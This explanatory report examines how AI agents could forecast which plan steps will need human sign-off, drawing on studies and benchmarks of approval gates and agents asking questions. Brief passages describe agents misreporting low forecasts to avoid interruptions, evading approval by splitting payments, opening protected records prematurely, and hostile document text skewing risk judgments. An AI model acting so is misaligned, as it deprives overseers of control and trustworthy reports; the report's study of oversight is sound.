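# Forecasting which steps of an AI agent's plan will need human sign-off

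## Agents, plans and human sign-off

An AI agent that writes a plan before acting can estimate, for each step, the probability that a person will have to approve that step before it runs. This estimate is a sign-off forecast. The practice is new, and most of what researchers know about it comes from related questions, such as how agents ask for permission and how well they predict their own failures.

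In this report, an agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a shell (a program that runs typed commands), a web browser or a payment service. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use the company's Claude models, uses nearly the same definition. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists an agent's parts as a language model that makes the decisions, the tools, and written instructions on how to behave.

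The model runs in a loop. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes one turn. The model receives a description of the current state, retrieves what it needs from memory, and decides on an action. A tool carries out the action, and the model observes the result and revises the plan if necessary. The loop repeats until the model gives a final answer or reaches a limit on steps, time or money. The software around the model, which engineers call the harness, enforces those limits. It can also hold an action until a person has reviewed it, and every form of human approval depends on that ability.

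Most stretches of unattended work are short. Anthropic found that its coding agent, Claude Code, typically worked for about 45 seconds before it stopped, but by January 2026 one stretch in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) cites a coding run of 25 hours. The share of software developers who use agents also rose, from 31% in 2025 to 59% in April 2026, according to surveys cited in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), though the later survey was smaller.

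### The written plan

An agent can choose each action as it goes, but many products now have it plan first. *Waypoint* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes how this works in coding agents, where it is called plan mode. When a user requests a new feature, the agent reads the related files, searches for anything that depends on them and runs commands to trace how data moves through the program. It then drafts a plan, listing the files it intends to change and how it intends to change them. In Claude Code, edits normally stay blocked until the user approves the plan, according to Anthropic's documentation.

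Plan time is the moment when the agent has a plan but has not yet run any step that changes anything. The agent may already have read a great deal, because reading changes nothing, and a forecast can use all of what it has read.

Plans vary in form. In Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, a plan is a list of steps in ordinary language, each with a title, some details and the name of the component that will carry it out. When asked to make a spreadsheet of recent papers on a topic, the system wrote a two-step plan in which a web-browsing component finds the papers and gathers their details, and a coding component then puts the details into a file. Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic-UI*, considered writing plans as programs, which would allow more complicated logic, but chose plain sentences because users can read and edit them.

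Neither the agent that follows a plan nor the person who checks it can rely on it completely. Felder and colleagues cite an analysis of 16,991 runs of programming agents in which good plans helped, poor plans did worse than no plan, and agents often departed from their plans. Some departures are by design. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) separates "predefined" planning, where the agent keeps to a fixed sequence even if a step fails, from "sequential" planning, where the number and order of later steps may change along the way. A list of forecasts can cover every step of a predefined plan, but under sequential planning it may lack some steps that will need approval because the agent has not added them to the plan yet.

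### Three ways to bring a person in

Sign-off is a person's explicit consent to a step, given before the step runs. The reviewer is the person the agent asks for sign-off. Current systems involve the reviewer at three points, and many use more than one.

One form of sign-off is approval of the whole plan. *Waypoint* and Magentic-UI both work this way, and the laboratory agent in *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026) is a very clear example. Before the agent starts a series of experiments, the scientist sees a single card showing the samples the agent may touch, the objective, the method and the maximum number of injections into the instrument. If the scientist clicks Approve, the agent runs the whole series without asking again, and the software checks every submission against the approved limits. One decision can replace many here because the card limits everything the agent can submit.

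Few office or programming tasks have such clear limits, and people read plans less carefully than the arrangement assumes. Of ten software practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues, six described skimming plans, capping the time they spent on them or passing them through, and five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then inspected the resulting code line by line. Leaving the careful check until afterwards is reasonable for code, which a programmer can usually revert, but not for a payment. Poor review is partly a problem with the plans themselves, since a long list of proposed changes doesn't show which ones rest on guesses.

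A run-time gate is a check that a rule, a classifier or a person applies to a single action just before it executes. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Guardrails and human review* describes the process. Suppose the model decides to use a tool that cancels an order. Instead of running the tool, the harness records an interruption and saves the state of the work. Once someone approves or rejects the action, the same run resumes from where it stopped, possibly much later.

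To decide which actions the gate stops, Magentic-UI's developers gave every type of action one of three labels. The system asks the user about actions that are always irreversible, such as uploading a file, and goes ahead with those that never are, such as scrolling a page. If an action might be irreversible, such as clicking a button, a second language model judges each case. OpenAI's guide recommends human oversight for actions that are sensitive, irreversible or high in stakes, such as cancelling orders, authorising large refunds and making payments.

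Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 agent systems in production as of April 2026 and found run-time approval in 15. They also explain that permissions granted at the start cannot replace it, because new sub-goals appear during the work, the outside world changes, and the agent replans. But run-time approval interrupts people, and they say a single request to reorganise some login code can set off dozens of prompts. Anthropic's sample of nearly a million tool uses suggests that most such prompts guard against little, since Claude classified only 0.8% of the uses as irreversible. Reviewers who click "approve" all day stop looking closely, a problem known as approval fatigue.

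An agent can also ask the user when it is unsure. This depends on the agent detecting a problem, whereas a gate stops the agent regardless. *SemaClaw* (2026), which describes a personal assistant, separates the two. A permission request shows the user the tool and the proposed inputs, while the user's answer to a question feeds into the agent's next piece of reasoning. Claude Code makes the same division, and Anthropic notes that it asks clarifying questions especially often in plan mode, before it has proposed anything.

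In Anthropic's study, which again relied on Claude to sort the cases, only 11% of Claude Code's pauses were to get approval before an action. The most common reason was to offer a choice between approaches (35%), and another 12% were due to missing passwords or access. Anyone using records of pauses to study sign-off should therefore expect most of them to have other causes. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic interprets this as a sign that the model has some grasp of its own uncertainty, but adds that it may still be stopping at the wrong moments.

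Designers can combine the triggers for a gate and for a question in one rule. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the agent turns to a person if its estimated probability of success falls below a threshold, if the action belongs to a set of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds what the agent may spend alone. However, the rule applies only to the current action, so the reviewer gets no advance notice of later steps.

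### What a forecast adds

Approval of a whole plan comes early but doesn't distinguish between steps. Gates and questions apply to particular steps, but only once the agent reaches them. A sign-off forecast gives the probability, at plan time, that each step will need sign-off.

The most obvious use of these forecasts is scheduling. If an agent stops for approval at two in the morning, it does nothing until someone wakes up. It can save its state and send an email, as the *Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests, but it still loses those hours. A reviewer who knows in advance that the fourth step will almost certainly need a decision can keep ten minutes free for it or find a colleague with the authority to make it.

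An agent can also ask some questions before it starts work. Mozannar and colleagues argue that resolving a misunderstanding before execution takes far less time than correcting it afterwards, because execution may take anywhere from minutes to hours. Developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) said they plan jointly with their agents because agents left alone often fill gaps in their instructions wrongly. With a forecast, the reviewer knows where to look for such gaps, and may also decide to reject the plan outright. If seven steps out of ten will probably need sign-off, doing the job by hand might be quicker, and it is better to learn that before the agent has done half the work.

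Felder and colleagues built *Waypoint*, a system in which the plan marks each assumption with its supporting evidence, highlights unusual decisions, and labels the results that only a person can judge. Sixteen developers each reviewed one plan in this form and one in their agent's ordinary plan mode. They reported more control with *Waypoint* but took longer. The study bears on forecasting only indirectly, since the labels carry no probabilities and concern the quality of the work more than permission to do it. Still, it is some evidence that pointing reviewers to the parts that matter changes how they review, though it may not save them time.

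A probability is more useful than a yes or no because different users can choose different thresholds. A step is flagged if its forecast is at or above the chosen threshold. Flagging alone does not stop the agent, so the harness still needs a gate at that step, and probably at others.

### The refund example

Suppose a company has overcharged some of its customers and asks an agent to refund them. The agent reads what it can and writes a plan of six steps, each with a forecast of whether it will need human sign-off. The table shows the plan, with invented numbers, and what happened when the agent carried it out.

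| Step | Forecast | Did it need sign-off? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read billing records | 0.05 | No |
| 2. Work out who was overcharged | 0.10 | Yes |
| 3. Correct customer records | 0.30 | No |
| 4. Issue refunds | 0.95 | Yes |
| 5. Email customers | 0.60 | Yes |
| 6. Post an internal summary | 0.05 | No |
| 7. Amend a tax entry (not in the plan) | None | Yes |

The refunds and the emails went as forecast. Step 2, which had looked like arithmetic, unexpectedly needed sign-off because two contracts conflicted, and a person had to approve one reading of them before the agent could determine who was owed money. Later the agent found that it had to amend a tax entry, an unplanned step that also needed sign-off.

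With a threshold of 0.5, the agent flags steps 4 and 5. Step 2 and the tax entry are missed steps because they needed sign-off and the agent did not flag them. The tax entry was not in the plan, so no threshold would catch it. If the company lowers the threshold to 0.25, the agent also stops at step 3, which is a needless pause because that step did not need sign-off.

The older methods would also have had difficulties here. A reviewer approving the whole plan would have seen six sensible lines and no mention of contracts or tax. A gate on payments would have caught the refunds at step 4 but not the calculation at step 2, because working out a sum has no outside effect. By then, the wrong names might have been on the list. The agent could have dealt with step 2 by asking a question, provided it noticed that the contracts disagreed.

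The table doesn't show whether these were good forecasts, because that depends on what "need" means and how much the agent could have known. Company policy may require a signature on every refund, while the emails perhaps needed one only because this reviewer would have wanted to see them. Mozannar and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to tune how often Magentic-UI interrupts its users, and reported that they had no ground truth for the right moment. The agent could have read the contracts when it made the plan, so its forecast of 0.10 may have been careless, but perhaps nobody could have foreseen the tax entry.

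Forecasts are also hard to score one step at a time. Step 3 had a forecast of 0.30 and needed no sign-off, but that doesn't show whether 0.30 was right. Over many plans, one can check calibration (whether about 30% of the steps given a 30% forecast turn out to need sign-off) and discrimination (how well the forecasts rank steps that need sign-off above those that don't). Researchers often measure discrimination by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Both checks require knowing what happened at the steps nobody looked at, so someone has to audit a random sample of unflagged steps.

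Current agents may not forecast the need for sign-off accurately or report their forecasts candidly. High forecasts lead to interruptions, so if training rewards an agent for finishing tasks without them, it might give step 2 a low forecast because of that reward rather than anything in the contracts.

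## What it means for a step to need sign-off

Four steps in the refund example have a "Yes" in the last column, but not all for the same reason. "Need" has at least four senses here, and a step can need sign-off in one sense but not the others.

### Four senses of need

A step needs sign-off by rule if a rule that binds the agent forbids the step until a designated person consents, and nobody has yet given consent that covers it. The second condition matters because some rules allow standing approvals. In the Amazon Web Services guidance page *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, a reviewer can approve a narrowly defined operation once and let later operations of the same pattern go ahead. For example, if a finance manager has already approved all refunds of up to $50 to the customer's original card, a $40 refund to that card needs no further approval.

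A step needs sign-off by preference if the person responsible for the result would want the agent to ask first, knowing what it is about to do and what might follow. The definition has to describe an informed person at a fixed moment because people's actual wishes change. A manager might let a step through in the evening that they would have wanted to review in the morning. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, software practitioners based permission decisions on the scope and risk of the action, the task and the environment. How closely they watched the agent also depended on trust, time and fatigue.

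A step needs sign-off by benefit if a review would improve the outcome. V₁ is the value of the outcome if a reviewer looks at the step, and V₀ is its value if the step runs unseen. The step needs sign-off when V₁ − V₀ > 0 or, on a stricter version, when the difference outweighs the reviewer's time and the delay. Only one of the two outcomes ever happens, so nobody observes the difference directly.

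Finally, a step needs sign-off by dependence if the agent would have to stop or guess without something that only a person can supply, such as a decision, a password or a fact that nobody has written down. Anything the agent could look up does not count. In the model of *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), either a search of existing records or a person's answer can settle a missing requirement, and the agent withdraws its question if the search succeeds first.

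To apply the four senses to the refund example, suppose company policy requires approval only for payments and tax entries. The reviewer settled the list of customers at step 2, so she considers the refunds routine, but she wants to read the emails and hear about anything involving tax. She approves the refunds, the emails and the tax entry unchanged, and all three turn out to be correct.

| Step | Forecast | By rule | By preference | By benefit | By dependence |
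|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2. Work out who was overcharged | 0.10 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. Issue refunds | 0.95 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 5. Email customers | 0.60 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 7. Amend a tax entry | None | Yes | Yes | No | No |

With a threshold of 0.5, the agent flagged the refunds and the emails. Whether the same forecasts count as correct depends on how we define needing sign-off. Judged by rule, the agent was right about the refunds, paused needlessly at the emails, and missed the tax entry. Judged by preference, it was right about the emails, paused needlessly at the refunds, and missed step 2 and the tax entry. Judged by benefit or by dependence, both pauses were needless and the agent missed the one step that needed sign-off.

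### A review that rarely changes anything

American tax law has a real example of a refund that needs approval because a rule requires it, even though the approval is rarely useful. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cannot pay most kinds of tax refund above $2 million, or $5 million for many corporations, until 30 days after it reports the case to Congress's Joint Committee on Taxation, whose staff review it. According to *Joint Committee Review of Refund Cases*, a post on the tax-law blog Procedurally Taxing, the committee received 361 cases in fiscal year 2021, and its staff wrote memoranda of concern on 17. The next year they reviewed 423 cases and wrote 11 memoranda.

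An agent preparing such a refund should therefore forecast close to 1 if "need" means that the law requires a review. If it means that the review will produce a formal objection, the forecast should be about 0.05 based on the 2021 figures, or 0.03 based on the 2022 figures. Reviews may be useful more often than that, because the staff usually settle their questions by phone or email, according to *Joint Committee (JC) Cases*, a section of the IRS manual. IRS employees may also prepare a case more carefully when they know someone will check it.

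Reviewing every case can be sensible even if most cases, taken individually, don't need it. The 17 memoranda of 2021 cut refunds by $24 million, or about $67,000 per case reviewed.

A step can benefit from sign-off even if no rule requires it and the reviewer doesn't want to be asked. Suppose that at step 3 the agent had replaced a customer's new address with an old one. The reviewer would have caught the error at a glance, but no rule covered the step and she would have told the agent not to bother her with it. Dependence without benefit occurs when the agent guesses at something it should have asked about and guesses correctly. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Designing for Doubt*, point out that AgentBench, a test of agents, gives full credit for such guesses in its database tasks, because the scoring compares only the final state of the database.

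### Permission, information, refusal and intervention

An agent can have permission to take a step without knowing all the relevant facts, or the reverse. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) is a test that scores acting, asking permission, requesting a fact and refusing as separate answers. It gives the example of two files called final_report.pdf. Asking which one the user means is a request for information, while asking whether to delete a file permanently is a request for permission.

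Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose a different remedy for each kind of gap. If a user says "give Sarah a bonus" without an amount, a reason or a surname, the agent should ask for exactly those details. If it cannot tell whether its last action worked, it should run one limited check and involve a person only if the check fails. If the next action would make a binding commitment that the user has not approved, it should state the consequences and ask for approval. Only the last case requires sign-off in the strict sense of consent, though a manager who replies "refund her $40" gives both information and consent.

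The conflicting contracts at step 2 may or may not require sign-off. If a later amendment in the company's files settles which contract governs, the agent needs a better search, not a person. If nobody has decided which contract governs, someone with the authority to bind the company has to decide, and that decision is a sign-off on the calculation. A company that wants forecasts for scheduling may care about pauses for information as well as pauses for sign-off, but it should record them separately, since the colleague who knows the customer's bank details may not be the one who can approve the payment.

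Grounds for refusal are different because consent does not remove them. If a court has ordered the company to preserve its billing records, a manager's approval does not make it acceptable to delete them. A high sign-off forecast for that deletion would mislead the reviewer into thinking that her consent was enough. An intermediate case is a step that the user may take but the agent may not, even with consent. For example, OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate a screen, requires the user to take over for the final step of changing a password and for bypassing a browser's safety warning.

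A reviewer's intervention is weaker evidence that a step needed sign-off than it looks. She may rewrite a good email because she dislikes the greeting, then approve forty wrong refunds out of approval fatigue. The log will show an intervention on the email and none on the refunds, even though it was the refunds that needed correcting. An unchanged approval is also weak evidence that a step didn't need sign-off, since a rule may require sign-off whether or not the reviewer finds anything to correct.

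### Hard cases

Two steps that are harmless on their own may be harmful together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for limiting what agents may do, describes an agent with permission to buy one item that delegates the job to two purchasing agents, each with permission to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the company ends up with two items. In the refund plan, the agent reads the billing records at step 1 and posts a summary to an internal channel at step 6. If outside contractors can read the channel and the summary names the customers, the two steps together leak customer information.

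Stopping either step would prevent the leak, so if we judge each one assuming the other goes ahead, both need sign-off by benefit, even though one review would be enough. A workable convention assigns the need to the last step at which someone can still prevent the harm, which here is the posting. The forecast for that step then depends on what the agent read earlier. Whether a rule requires sign-off for a step can also depend on earlier steps. Zhou and Zhang suggest a shared limit from which each purchasing agent must reserve its share before it buys, so that the second purchase exceeds the limit even though it looks identical to the first.

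When a rule requires approval only above a certain amount, the agent has to forecast the amount. Suppose the policy requires approval only for refunds over $500. At plan time the agent has not yet worked out who is owed what, so its forecast for step 4 should be the probability that at least one refund will exceed $500. The agent also has to know whether the limit applies to each refund or to the whole batch. Forty refunds of $60 total $2,400, so they need approval only if the limit applies to the batch. The IRS manual has detailed rules on what to add up. A refund may span several tax years and includes any penalties and interest paid back, but employees must not add a refund from certain partnership audits to the same taxpayer's other refunds. If a rule doesn't define what to add up, an agent could avoid approval by splitting a payment, perhaps without intending to.

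The person most affected by a step may have no authority over it. An overcharged customer may know better than anyone what her contract was meant to cover, and her account manager will have to deal with her complaints, but neither can consent to a payment from the company's funds. The agent can treat what they say only as evidence. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, the agent can use a trusted directory to find an approved recipient's address, but an instruction in a document to copy in someone else doesn't authorise it to do so. This is why need by preference refers to the responsible person, and why the account manager's wish to hear about the refunds doesn't create a need for her sign-off.

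It isn't always obvious who has authority, though. The Joint Committee on Taxation's *Joint Committee Statutory Refund Review* says the committee's staff cannot require the IRS to adjust a refund. Yet the IRS pays no part of a refund while the staff object to it. The law requires only a report and a waiting period, but in practice the staff have a veto. A forecaster who read only the statute would wrongly conclude that nobody's consent was necessary.

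Two competent reviewers may disagree about whether the emails needed checking. If need is defined by rule, their disagreement matters only if the rule gives both of them a say. If it is defined by preference, each is right about what she herself would want to check, so the forecast has to be for a specific reviewer. If each is equally likely to be on duty and only one would want to see the emails, the correct forecast is 0.5, even though nothing about the emails is uncertain. If need is defined by benefit, later events may settle the disagreement, unless the reviewers disagree about what makes a good email.

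This sort of disagreement is common. Pochampally had three computer-science students label 156 short scenarios. A majority agreed on 149 of them, but in 70 of those the vote was two to one. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.543 on whether the agent should act or hold back, and 0.437 on which of the four responses it should give. The students also cast 52.8% of their votes for going ahead in twelve scenarios where the user had still asked for something narrower than the proposed action. They had nothing at stake, and people answerable for real refunds might agree more or be stricter. But a "needed sign-off" label from one person may well depend on who that person is.

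### Fixing the sense by written policy

Arguably, a sign-off forecast has no truth value until someone chooses what "need sign-off" means. A probability is the probability of some event, and "Step 4 will need sign-off" describes one event if it means that policy requires a signature and a different one if it means that the reviewer will find a mistake. Until the forecaster or the user settles which event is in question, no outcome can count for or against the forecast of 0.95. Two agents could give the refunds 0.95 and 0.05 and both be well calibrated if they were forecasting different events.

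The argument is sound, but it matters less for some steps than for others. Reading a billing record needs no sign-off in any of the four senses, so a low forecast is right whichever sense is meant. The choice matters for steps that need sign-off in some senses but not others, and those are mostly the steps people want forecasts for. Counting a step whenever any sense applies would also give a definite answer. The escalation rule in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* is of this type, since any one of its three triggers is enough. But the reviewer can't tell from a single combined number whether to provide a signature, an opinion or a missing fact.

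Organisations can define "needs sign-off" for themselves by writing a policy, and many already do. OpenAI lists actions that always require confirmation immediately beforehand, including financial transactions, deleting data and sending messages on the user's behalf. Other actions, such as uploading or renaming files, can go ahead if the user's original instructions explicitly allow them. Under this policy the refunds and the emails both need sign-off, whatever the reviewer thinks of them, and an agent given the list can forecast both with confidence. OpenAI also tells developers not to ask for confirmation early or bundle unclear future steps into one confirmation, so approval of the plan would not count as approval of the refunds. The agent can still forecast these steps under the policy, because a forecast gives notice without asking for consent.

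Written policy has a safety advantage too. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian want tool-specific policies, rather than the model's reading of a request, to determine which actions are high-impact. AWS supports a similar approach on security grounds, because hostile text in a document could lead a language model to classify a dangerous action as low-risk.

However, policies differ, and a forecast that is right under one can be wrong under another. In Magentic-UI, uploading a file always requires the user's approval, whereas OpenAI accepts permission given in the original instructions. Even a single company's guidance can conflict. AWS's security page lets agents read data freely but requires one reviewer's approval for low-risk changes to it. Under AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from the same body of guidance, agents carry out low-risk, reversible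 actions alone, notify an operator of medium-risk ones, and wait for approval of high-risk or irreversible ones. Step 3, correcting customer records, is a low-risk change that the company can undo, so it needs approval under the security page but not under AGENTREL02-BP05.

Most policies also contain words that someone has to interpret. OpenAI's list includes posting on the user's behalf to a third party, and it is unclear whether a colleague who reads the internal summary counts as a third party. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of AI systems the Act classes as high-risk, has both very loose and very exact provisions. The first four paragraphs of the European Commission's *Article 14* (text consolidated as at 27 July 2026) require that people can oversee these systems effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy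 and context of use". The people overseeing a system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand its limits, notice if they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it.

These paragraphs don't identify any action that must wait for consent. Even if the refund agent counted as high-risk, a company couldn't tell from them whether someone has to approve the emails. They regulate the reviewer's ability to intervene, but leave the provider and the organisation using the system to decide when she should.

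The fifth paragraph is much more specific, covering remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act or decide on the basis of a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. An agent whose plan included acting on a match could put the probability of needing sign-off at almost 1. If the two reviewers disagreed, the agent could not act on the match, since both must confirm it. But the requirement does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so a forecaster working for a police force would have to check that law first.

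Organisations don't always follow even exact rules, so past reviews are an unreliable record of which cases needed one. *Large Dollar Refunds Are Not Always Examined* (2020), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA), found 5,416 taxpayer accounts with a refund above the threshold for review by the Joint Committee. The IRS said it had sent 973 of them to the committee. Many of the others were exempt under a Treasury regulation, but some legally needed review and never got it. In 74 cases employees had not passed the return on for examination, and in another 47 an examiner had looked at the case but not referred it. An agent that learned from these records would underestimate how many refunds legally need review.

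Policy is weakest on problems that its writers did not foresee. If "needs sign-off" means only "is on the list", the agent made no mistake at step 2, because no list of sensitive actions includes working out a sum. A company could instead base its policy on the benefit of human review, as AWS does when it recommends pausing only for decisions "where human judgment actually changes the outcome". That wording covers the conflicting contracts, but it only defines what "needs sign-off" means. The agent still has to work out which steps qualify when it writes the plan.

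## What can be known before the plan runs

The refund agent lacked three kinds of information when it wrote its plan. It had not read that two contracts conflicted, it had not foreseen that the job would involve a tax entry, and it could not be sure it would follow the six steps in the order listed.

Even a forecaster that made the best possible use of everything available at plan time would still be uncertain. Suppose ten jobs look exactly alike when the agent plans them, and step 3 later needs sign-off in three of them. The best forecast is 0.30 for all ten, even though it will look too high for seven jobs and too low for three. How often a forecaster has to give such middling numbers depends on how much of the missing information it can get before the work starts.

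### Facts the agent has not read

A single record can decide whether a step is allowed. *DeputyBench* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) has 100 office tasks built around such records, with two versions of each task. In one task, an employee asks the agent to pay an invoice to a new recipient, and company policy requires the recipient to have passed verification. The verification record shows a pass in one version and a failure in the other, and everything else is the same. In 98 of the 100 tasks, the request is identical, character for character, in both versions.

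A forecaster who has seen only the request must therefore give both versions the same probability, which should be 0.5 if they are equally common. Zhao and Lin trained a simple text classifier on the tasks to check that the wording did not reveal the version. It got half of them right, with an AUROC of 0.5.

DeputyBench scores actions, not forecasts, and in the forbidden version of a task the agent is supposed to hold back whether or not anyone could give consent. But 21 of the tasks depend on whether the person concerned has agreed, and another 15 depend on whether an existing authorisation covers the action. These facts determine whether a rule requires sign-off for a step.

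Reading the record before forecasting would help, but in 42 of the tasks some of that reading is itself restricted. For example, the agent may open the recipient's bank details only if the recipient has passed verification.

Even the best of 11 model configurations, GPT 6.2 Astra, handled both versions correctly in only 59.8% of tasks. Gemini 4 Neon scored 59.3%, and guessing would score 25%. Across all the models, 78.3% of the violations in forbidden versions were cases of opening a protected record too early, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made with enough evidence. This mix would differ in a set of tasks with fewer protected records. On the 42 tasks with restricted reading, Gemini 4 Neon opened something too early in 82% of the forbidden versions, then correctly refused to go any further.

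Asking agents for precise forecasts could make this worse, since the natural way to make a forecast more precise is to read more. It seems better to treat opening a protected record as a step in the plan, with its own forecast, and to forecast the later steps from what the agent already has permission to read.

Zhao and Lin also tried telling agents what to check. On 12 separate tasks with restricted reading, four models succeeded between 31% and 86% of the time without help. With a checklist of about sixty words, which named the conditions to confirm but didn't reveal whether they held, all four reached at least 97%. These agents could apply a condition when given it, but often failed to think of it themselves. The sample is small, and only the largest of the four gains remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The checklist also came from people who already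 knew which conditions mattered.

### Gaps that appear only on inspection

Often an agent doesn't know which fact it is missing. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or muddled three to five pieces of information in each of 300 tasks, half in software engineering and half in writing SQL database queries. They call these gaps blockers. One question is about the number of "quick pit stops" but doesn't define quick, and another is about schools in northern California but names southern ones.

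The agent must resolve every blocker to pass a task, but its files don't contain the answers. It can ask a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies the missing answer if the question targets a blocker and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant.

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with a measure called Ask-F1. Precision, P, is the share of questions that target a blocker. Recall, R, is the share of blockers that the agent asks about. Then

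Ask-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Ask-F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. For example, an agent that asks 50 questions and finds four of five blockers has 80% recall but only 8% precision, so its Ask-F1 is 14.5%.

The table gives the results for four models. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

| Model | SQL: passed with all facts given | SQL: passed when it had to ask | SQL: Ask-F1 | Software: passed with all facts given | Software: passed when it had to ask | Software: Ask-F1 |
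|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 22.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 32.1% | 67.3% | 1.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 44.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 57.5% | 69.1% | 9.4% | 29.9% |

The two GPT models rarely asked questions. Gemini asked more on the SQL tasks, but only 36% of those questions addressed a blocker. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models do worse on software because they know so much general engineering practice that they fill gaps with common patterns without noticing that anything was missing.

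These blockers concern information, so HiL-Bench is about need by dependence, not permission. It scores questions that agents ask during the work, but one variation comes close to a plan-time test. Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the SQL task descriptions and the simulated colleague but no access to the database or the business documents, and its recall fell from 61% to 11%. The blockers it failed to identify were mostly missing or ambiguous details. It did better with contradictions, which are often visible in the request itself.

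The 11% applies to an agent that plans from the request alone. An agent that searched the database first would probably find more of the gaps, and for these tasks it could do nearly all of the searching before it changed anything. In software tasks, though, some gaps may not show until the agent has edited the code and run it.

Newer models do much better. In the current ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.67 and Claude Fable 5.2 has 77.33, compared with 38.33 for Claude Opus 4.6. The scores appear to be pass rates over both kinds of task. Claude Opus 4.6 had a combined rate of only 24% in the original paper, so the test has probably changed, and comparisons within the ranking are safer than comparisons between the two sources.

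Training also helps. Trinh and colleagues trained Qwen3 32B, a smaller open model, with a reward for each question that addressed a blocker, a penalty for irrelevant or repeated questions, and a bonus for the share of blockers found. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026), a blog post about the same work, reports that Ask-F1 rose by 28 points on SQL and 17 on software. Training on one kind of task also improved results on the other. The test sets had only 30 tasks each. The model learned to notice gaps while working, and it is unclear whether it also became better at predicting them.

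### Steps the agent has not foreseen

Some decisions become clear only once the work is under way. For *JarvisBench*, Chen and Chen (2026) searched a catalogue of 2,038 tasks for ones in which an agent could make real progress alone but would then reach a decision that belonged to the user, such as a preference or an authorisation. They rejected any task in which the request merely left out an obvious detail. This gave them 20 tasks for a single agent, six of which depend on the user's authorisation, and ten larger projects for several agents.

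A second model watches the working agent, pauses it when a decision seems to be the user's to make, asks the user one question and passes the answer back. With GPT-5.6-Sol as the watcher, scores on the single-agent tasks rose by 4.9 to 24.7 points out of 100, depending on which model did the work. Claude Opus 4.8's score rose from 59.0 to 83.1, with an average of 0.7 questions per task.

Asking the user a well-timed question in the middle of a job can evidently help a lot. But Chen and Chen compared this with having no user available after the initial request, not with asking at plan time, so asking earlier might have produced some of the same gains. They also deliberately chose tasks with late decisions, so we can't infer from their results how common such decisions are.

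The user in JarvisBench was a language model too, and simulated users can be unrealistically helpful. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Zhou (2026) recorded 19 people answering agents' questions about planning problems. After an incorrect plan, 43% of the people's replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with 7% of replies from an ordinary simulated user.

In Zhou's 43 tasks, which included scheduling drivers and assigning nurses, the agents' requests and records lacked some of the relevant facts. The first plans of four leading models were infeasible on 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when the models had all the facts from the start. An infeasible plan has to change, so forecasts made for it may cover steps that never run, and the replacement steps have no forecasts.

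An agent can estimate the probability that a step missing from its plan will need sign-off, even if it can't identify the step. The refund plan could have included this probability on an extra line. If an unlisted step had needed sign-off in 3 of the company's last 20 refund jobs, 0.15 would be a reasonable starting point. The reviewer would then have known that the plan's six lines might not cover the whole job, even though she would not have known to expect a tax entry.

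### Departures from the plan

An agent may depart from its plan even if it has read everything relevant and thought of every step. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* tests this with three models, DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. The tasks came from four benchmarks: ALFWorld (chores in a simulated home), Mind2Web and WebArena (web tasks), and SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software). Each model wrote a plan and then worked in an ordinary loop, with the plan in view but not enforced. A program then matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. It counted a plan as followed only if every step it could check occurred in the declared order, with other actions allowed in between.

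On WebArena, the agents kept their plans in 42% to 68% of runs, depending on the model. On the other three benchmarks, the figure was between 12% and 45%. Longer plans did worse, most clearly on ALFWorld:

| Length of plan (ALFWorld) | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 steps | 36.7% | 36.5% | 49.6% |
| 6–7 steps | 21.4% | 9.5% | 4.8% |
| 8–10 steps | 0.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

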